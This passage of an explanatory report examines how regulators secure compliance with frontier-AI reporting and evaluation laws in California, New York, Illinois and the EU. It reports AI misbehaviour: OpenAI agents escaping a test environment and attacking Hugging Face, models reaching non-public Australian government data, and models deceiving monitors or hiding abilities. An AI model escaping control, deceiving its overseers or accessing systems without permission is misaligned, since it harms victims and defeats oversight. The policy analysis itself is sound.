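# How regulators secure compliance with mandatory reporting and evaluation rules for frontier AI developers

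## The new duties, the firms they bind and the authorities that enforce them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Until recently, they decided for themselves what to publish about the dangers of these models and who could test them. Four laws now limit part of that discretion: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and the European Union's AI Act. The state laws require a very small group of firms to publish safety frameworks (documents on how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk), and all four laws require reports of serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, and the EU requires developers to test their models.

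Several of the authorities that enforce these laws are new to the task and still hiring, while the firms are rich and know far more about their models than any official does. Regulators of banks, drugs and aircraft have faced similar problems for decades, with mixed results, and much of what is known about securing compliance comes from their experience.

### Reporting duties and evaluation duties

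A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell the public or an authority something, such as the outcome of a risk assessment or the fact that an incident happened. An evaluation duty is a legal duty to test a model, or to let an outsider test or audit it. A regulator depends on both because it starts out knowing less than the firm. If a model used inside the company that built it begins to deceive the staff who monitor it, the evidence will be in the company's own logs, and the state will probably not learn of it unless someone inside passes it on. A reporting duty compels the company to do so. But a firm can report only what it has noticed. A developer that runs few tests, or weak ones, will have little to report and may still comply fully with its reporting duty. An evaluation duty requires that the model be tested. If an outsider does the testing or audit, the regulator also gains a way to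 judge whether the firm's own account is complete.

The California legislature explained in the statute itself why reporting should be compulsory. According to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislature also found that prompt incident reports let the government respond when a dangerous capability appears. New York's legislators adopted both findings almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither state required outside evaluation. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats the Illinois audit as the break with this pattern, since the earlier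 frameworks generally rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

### What the four laws require

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological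 or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The reporting duty applies to "critical safety incidents", a narrower term that covers four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Only the last category can apply before anyone has been harmed, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's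 weights to any of the three states if nobody was hurt.

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the AI Act's category for broadly capable models, with heavier duties for those that have "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, GPAI with systemic risk |
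|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (revenue over $500 million) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of it | Summary of training content; technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request |
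| What they report, to whom and how fast | Critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk every three months (large) | Critical safety incidents to DIGIT in 72 hours; quarterly summaries (large) | Critical safety incidents to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General in 72 hours; quarterly summaries (large) | Serious incidents to the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" |
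| Outside evaluation or audit | None required | None required | Annual independent audit of large developers | Provider must test its own model; the AI Office may evaluate it or appoint experts to do so |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to register | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
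| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency for registration | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (registration); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) | 2 August 2025 (duties); 2 August 2026 (Commission's enforcement powers) |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York, that warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to state guidance described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

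Under the state laws, a large developer must write its own framework, and it breaks the law if it fails to comply with that framework. Accusations of such breaches are already in dispute in California. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state sets the thresholds or the mitigations, so a developer that promises little in its framework has little to violate. For example, a Californian framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and each transparency report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators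 took part, but a developer could apparently satisfy both requirements by disclosing that it used almost none.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closes part of that gap by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The version that the authorities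 have a right to see is also redacted. The audit covers compliance with the framework and transparency rules, and the Act does not direct the auditor to test a model.

The starting dates in Illinois are less clear than they appear in the table. The statute sets 1 January 2028 as the date for the framework and the audit, and 1 January 2027 for the registration of large developers, but its section on incident reports contains no date. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review places incident reporting in 2028, while The Paypers, a trade publication, describes the Illinois regime as starting in 2027. A cautious developer will prepare to report incidents from 2027.

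The EU comes closest to a true evaluation duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluations, and demand access to the model to do so, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for lesser categories of serious harm.

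The state laws require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

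These definitions cover "only a handful" of the largest developers, according to the National Law Review summary, which warns that falling computing costs may bring in more. The Paypers and Infobae name OpenAI and Anthropic as two that New York's law covers. The RAISE Act requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that register, so a fuller list should follow the deadline of 1 January 2027.

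### The authorities as of December 2026

California has the longest experience of any state, since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, as well as confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It must review the developers' incident reports but cannot fine anyone, and only the Attorney General can go to court. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may take evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, and the law forbids the developer to retaliate. Illinois has a similar protection, but New York's Act does not.

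On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation. Varona (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the state intends to close a "gap" in federal oversight, and that the proposals include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight requirements for developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The proposals are not yet binding, but standards set by the state would be a considerable departure from SB 53, under which each developer chooses its own.

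New York has created a specialised office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A large developer must file a statement of its identity, main owners and contact persons, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. Registration is therefore somewhat like a licence, although the Act does not empower DIGIT to refuse a complete filing on safety grounds. DIGIT can impose the daily $1,000 penalty after notice and a hearing, and it can write rules, including rules that add reporting or publication requirements. The Californian statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to extend the duties.

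DIGIT's staffing lags considerably behind its powers. Its first full-time employee arrived only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Some of the missing expertise may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which the governor launched alongside the portal with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the firms' frameworks. However, the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give the centre access to their models, so its evaluations will depend on the access that developers agree to give or that any customer can get.

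Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for bringing the lawsuits. On 17 November 2026, she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, assist investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals.

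In Europe, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles most of the enforcement. It receives incident reports, can demand documents and evaluate models, and prepares the Commission's decisions to impose fines. The powers to compel firms and to fine them took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Office has since sent its first requests for information (RFIs), which are formal demands for documents or answers that show compliance.

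### Features that shape enforcement

With so few firms, each regulator will deal repeatedly with the same small number of legal departments. New York and Illinois also fund the administration of their laws by charging the large developers proportionate shares of the cost. A regulator of thousands of restaurants can inspect a sample and publish compliance rates, but here a single firm that breaks the rules may represent a fifth of the industry. The states must also publish anonymised, aggregated information on incidents (California from January 2027, New York from 2028, Illinois by 2029), and it is hard to be informative about a handful of well-known companies without revealing which one is meant.

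For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the bottom of the "large" category, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The European maximum fine, by contrast, rises with turnover.

Another difficulty is that models can change faster than audits report on them. Developers commonly release several new or modified models in a year, and a transparency report is due no later than each release. The Illinois audit is annual, and the developer then has 30 days to publish the result, by which time it may have replaced the model that the auditor read about. Summaries of internal-use risk are more frequent, with a quarterly default. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state. New York requires DIGIT's agreement to a different schedule, and a guide in the National Law Review gives the current default as 30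 days after the end of each quarter.

Much of the evidence is secret, partly for good reason, since a full account of how a model evaded its controls could help an attacker. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. As a result, journalists, campaigners and rival firms will see very little of what the authorities see, although in other industries they often find violations before the regulator does.

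Jurisdictions also overlap. Once all the state duties apply, a large developer that learns that a model has probably deceived its monitors in a dangerous way will have 72 hours to notify New York and Illinois. It will have 15 days to notify California, counted from when it has discovered the incident in the sense used by California's law. The EU may not require a report at all, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. If a model's weights are stolen and nobody is injured, the European code calls for a report within five days, but the state definitions do not cover the theft. A federal rule could simplify some of this. Each state law allows developers to satisfy its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California, New York and Illinois all permit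 the offices that receive incident reports to pass them on to other government bodies, so the authorities can share at least some of what they learn.

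## What counts as compliance

Officials can judge compliance by comparing a developer's conduct with the wording of a rule or with its purpose. A developer can publish a framework, file its summaries on time and report no incidents, and an official may still not know whether it has done what the legislature wanted. The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's models depend on this difference. It also affects enforcement, because California's Attorney General can sue a developer that violates the wording of SB 53 but has much less power over one that follows the wording while defeating the purpose.

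### Wording and purpose

A developer complies formally when it does what the words of a rule require, and substantively when its conduct achieves the rule's purpose. The two usually overlap, but a developer can achieve one without the other, as California's duty to report internal-use risk illustrates. Suppose a developer tests its internal models thoroughly, discovers that one hides its actions from monitors, and sends the state a full account on time. It has complied in both senses. If it sends the same account a week late, it has breached the rule, although the state has still learned most of what it needed.

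Symbolic compliance means creating visible structures and documents that satisfy a rule's form without changing the conduct the rule targets. A developer might appoint an internal-risk committee, adopt a template and file a summary every quarter, while the teams that run the models never read the summaries and work as they did before. This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive anyone and the committee sincerely believes in its work.

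Creative compliance is the more deliberate practice of keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how companies kept debts off their balance sheets without breaking accounting rules, used the term in 1991. The legislative digest of SB 53, in a copy from the law firm Sidley, refers to a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk. A developer that wanted to avoid providing a summary might therefore stop producing anything it calls an assessment.

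A plain breach is conduct that violates the wording of a rule, whatever the motive. If a developer carries out an assessment but never sends the summary, a court can compare the rule with the facts and impose a penalty. Symbolic and creative compliance are harder to address. Authorities can amend the rule or persuade a judge to interpret it in light of its purpose.

### How firms and auditors shape the meaning of a rule

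Vague rules leave more room for symbolic compliance than precise ones. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how regulated organisations can end up deciding what a vague rule means. In her main example, American employment law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by employers but gave little indication of what compliance required. Employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another, often with exaggerated warnings about legal risk, until any respectable employer was expected to have them. Managers also adapted the law's aims to their own, for example by treating discrimination complaints as personality clashes. Judges then began to accept the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law,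 often without asking whether they worked.

Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because part of the law's content comes from the organisations it regulates. She and her colleagues analysed about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999, and reported in 2011 that judges had increasingly deferred to employers' structures.

Such structures sometimes work, however. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to bring women and black employees into management. Employers that made specific staff or committees responsible for this goal made more progress. An office that begins as a symbol can apparently become useful if someone in it has authority and is held responsible for the outcome.

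Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government, where the work was too large and too specialised for an auditor to watch. Auditors therefore examined the procedures, sign-offs and records that each organisation used to control its own work. To pass, an organisation had to produce records that an auditor could check. The auditor could then accurately certify that the records were in order without learning much about how patients were treated or students were taught. Power thought an audit could fail either by having no contact with the real work or by taking it over, so that staff concentrated on whatever the auditors counted.

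Power's criticism could apply to the Illinois audit, since the audit need not include any testing of a model. But an auditor could use its access to the developer's materials to choose a sample of past evaluations and compare the raw logs with the published results, much as a financial auditor counts some of the stock in a warehouse. Whether the audits verify conduct or only paperwork will depend largely on how often auditors do this.

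### When the firm writes the rule

The employers Edelman studied waited decades for the courts to adopt their view of the law, whereas the state laws make a frontier developer's own document the rule from the start. The developer writes the commitments, runs the tests that determine whether they apply and interprets them when their meaning is unclear. It may also change them, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, which scores the Act against ten principles, rates the Act's accountability provisions as "vague", partly because the Act requires no independent audit. The analysis concludes that the Act makes developers disclose what they intend to do, without any verification that they do it.

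Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic has responded to the incentive to promise little. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of submitting its more detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but, on Gallagher's reading, attaches no binding mitigations to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the Responsible Scaling Policy's core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has made several of the accusations discussed here, and her article does not include a reply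 from Anthropic on the separate framework.

OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026. The company announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that addresses specific regulatory obligations. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

Keeping a legal framework separate from a voluntary one is not necessarily evasive, since companies would have good reason to stop making ambitious promises if every one became enforceable. According to Gallagher's summary, the policy analyst Dean Ball has also argued that SB 53 is right to leave the standards open because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set them in law. Both points are reasonable, but the problem remains that the stricter promises may be in the document that is harder for the state to enforce.

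A firm threshold can also distort the judgement of the people who apply it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Gallagher describes two other companies that avoided a commitment by deciding that a model fell outside it. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Google had promised to run new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored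 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. The xAI release came before SB 53 took effect, so it broke at most a voluntary promise. Under the present laws, a similar release would be a breach if the company's framework contained no exception for coding models, and creative compliance if the company had written one in beforehand.

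### Two accusations against OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, prompted what may become the first test of SB 53. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's system card (safety report), describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that the classification should also have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken a commitment that was now legally binding.

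OpenAI defended itself by disputing what the clause meant, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said it had explained this in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

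Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

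If the clause required the safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI plainly breached it. If it required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the company complied formally, and whether it complied in substance depends on how good its proxy tests were. To show creative compliance, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI chose the narrow reading in order to release the model, and no one has produced any. Even an honest clarification constrains a developer only weakly if it appears in the same document as the first model it exempts. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Interpreting safety frameworks in a similar way would give developers a reason to write clearly, but whether a Californian court would do so is untested.

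The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

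The second accusation is easier to check. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tiers for any major release since then (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53.

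OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and had placed Astra at "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. That may be a good answer for the risks that both documents cover, but it is a poor one for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, as the Midas Project pointed out. The documents also address different scales of harm: the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while a catastrophic risk under SB 53 begins at just over 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but an evaluation designed around the higher threshold could miss risks that the statute covers.

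According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under its framework and their results. The developer may include this summary in a system card. OpenAI therefore seems to have breached the duty to publish if it assigned the tiers and left them out, or its own framework if it never assigned them. Neither would be symbolic compliance, because the promised document would not exist. The Astra dispute also supports making commitments specific, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one reads a sentence.

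### Incidents outside the reporting duty

A developer can also cause a serious incident without breaching a reporting duty if the legislature has defined the duty too narrowly. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hundreds of agents took part, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. Even so, the state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

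The wording of the statute largely explains this. SB 53 covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", in Davis Wright Tremaine's paraphrase. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody has reported an injury. The attack was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

The provision on deception is the closest fit because it requires no injury. Agents that slip out of a closed environment unnoticed have arguably deceived their developer. But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could make respectable arguments that exploiting a security flaw is different from deception, that the escape did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and that the exception for tests meant to provoke deception applies. These agents were being tested, though the test may not have been designed to provoke an escape.

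Under the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI could have met its reporting duty without telling the Office of Emergency Services about the incident, though it did disclose the incident publicly that month. The rule was mainly at fault. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the decision to settle for a narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

Other laws may still apply. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this argument, voluntary promises will have more legal force than the division between legal and voluntary frameworks suggests.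 The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, injunctions and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The lawsuit also concerns the quality of OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all these incidents, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas without giving investigators what they needed. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with the office and that every major AI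 laboratory faces the same challenge. No court has ruled on these allegations.

An incident in Australia raises the question of whom a developer must tell. The complaint says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, as IBTimes UK reported, and also refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. One of the systems was reportedly a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly took some time to inform the Australian authorities. It is hard to identify a reporting duty that this delay breached, even though it looks like a failure to report. SB 53 directs reports to a Californian office, and the EU's AI Act directs them to European authorities. Without death, injury or catastrophic harm, SB 53 would cover the access only under its provision on deception.

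Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when a data breach is likely to cause serious harm. That duty generally falls on the organisation that held the information, which here would be a government agency, and not on the outsider who gained access. The access itself may have been unlawful, but that is separate from the duty to report it. An agency that has not heard of a breach cannot assess it or warn anyone, so a developer that stays silent can delay the agency's compliance. On the available facts, OpenAI's delay may not have broken any reporting rule, even though it defeated the purpose of such rules.

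### How much detail to require

The authorities could prevent some of these problems by asking for more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, argues that early choices about the level of detail in frameworks and the handling of incident information will influence how California manages AI risk for years. It treats the law as a way to generate evidence, in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify their claims. This suggests that a framework should at least be specific enough for an outsider to determine whether the developer did what it promised. A commitment to publish a tier in four named categories meets that standard, while a commitment to "consider appropriate mitigations"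 does not.

Incident reports also need more detail. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, specifies only four items for the reporting form: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete the form in a few sentences. In the Hugging Face case, one of the most informative facts was that the victim discovered the attack before the developer did, but none of the four items covers how the developer found out. The state would learn far more, with little extra effort, if developers also had to report how long an incident went unnoticed and which safeguard failed.

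Longer reports are not always better, because a full technical account could help attackers, and Power's work suggests that developers would respond to a demand for length with boilerplate. The people who settle these questions also belong to a small professional circle. One writer of the Carnegie guide has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. Such moves bring scarce expertise to both sides, but they could also make the industry's view of adequate compliance the official one, as happened with the personnel managers and lawyers Edelman studied.

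The published frameworks still fall well short of this standard, if the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are a fair guide. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise, using public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, they considered how each company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them, treats them and assigns responsibility. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

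The index found that all five had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The index also recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the body whose judgement the company cited in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This resembles the pattern Edelman described, in which the law produces more documents but changes decisions little.

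However, the grades come from a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which chose the indicators and the reviewers. One reviewer is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The reviewers received the state laws only as background, so a low grade is not a finding of illegality. The index is better evidence of what the documents lack, which any reader can check, than of how the companies behave.

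### A short test

An official who wants to distinguish substantive from symbolic compliance could ask four questions about any framework, evaluation or report:

1. Did the developer settle the criterion before it knew the result? A threshold that acquires an exception when a model first crosses it has not constrained anyone.
2. Could the result have changed a decision, and who had the authority to change it? The best evidence is a release that the developer delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a test.
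3. Can someone independent of the developer check the conduct itself, for example by repeating an evaluation or reading the original logs?
4. Did the authority learn something that it could not have found in a press release or heard from the victim?

A "no" to one of these questions does not prove that compliance is symbolic. A careful developer may go a year without a test result that justifies delaying a release, and some logs are too sensitive to share widely. But if the answers are still "no" after several releases, the official should assume the documents have not affected the developer's conduct, and ask for evidence that they have.

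## How firms resist new rules

A developer can also reduce what the law requires by influencing a rule before it is final, or by asking a court or Congress to remove it afterwards. Frontier developers and their trade associations have tried all of these approaches since 2024, with mixed results. They opposed California's first frontier bill, which the governor vetoed, and won large cuts to the second, but Congress has not overridden the state laws, though many of them wanted it to. Most of this is ordinary, lawful politics, and some of the industry's objections are sound. Regulators have to work out which objections they could resolve by drafting the rule better.

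### Five responses to outside pressure

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver ranked organisations' responses to outside pressure on a scale from passive to active. Earlier theorists had mostly explained why organisations conform to what governments, professions and the public expect. Oliver argued that organisations also choose how far to conform. The definitions below follow Gutiérrez Rincón's *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*.

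- To *acquiesce* is to adopt what the outside body requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so in 2025 when they signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Google said it still feared that the rules would slow European AI.
- To *compromise* is to conform in part, by balancing demands or bargaining over them. In July 2024 Anthropic told a California legislator that it could support SB 1047, the state's first frontier bill, if the legislature amended it, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.
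- To *avoid* is to escape the need to conform, sometimes by disguising the fact that one has not. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model months before the safety report that developers customarily publish, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*.
- To *defy* is to reject a demand openly, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU code.
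- To *manipulate* is to try to change the demand itself, or to gain power over those who make it. Oliver's term sounds like an accusation, but it includes legal lobbying and campaign spending.

Avoidance is the hardest of these for officials to detect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the older term "avoision" for conduct much like creative compliance, and identifies three kinds of opportunity for it under the EU's AI Act: a company can place itself outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move itself or its system into a category with lighter duties. A developer would be using the first route if it kept a powerful model in-house and argued that it had never placed the model on the European market.

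Oliver also expected organisations to resist more where several authorities make conflicting demands, where a demand clashes with their goals, and where it limits their freedom to decide. She predicted that weaker legal coercion would make resistance more likely too. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post on her theory, reports this correctly, explaining that coercion should encourage acquiescence because organisations are reluctant to break laws. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) attributes the opposite prediction to her.

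Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American AI startups and found that the same entrepreneurs conformed to some pressures and resisted others. They generally welcomed privacy law, which matched their own values, but were more divided about the approval process for medical devices. This fits Oliver's view that the content of a demand affects whether firms resist it. However, startups that depend on their next investor may behave very differently from OpenAI or Google.

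### From SB 1047 to SB 53

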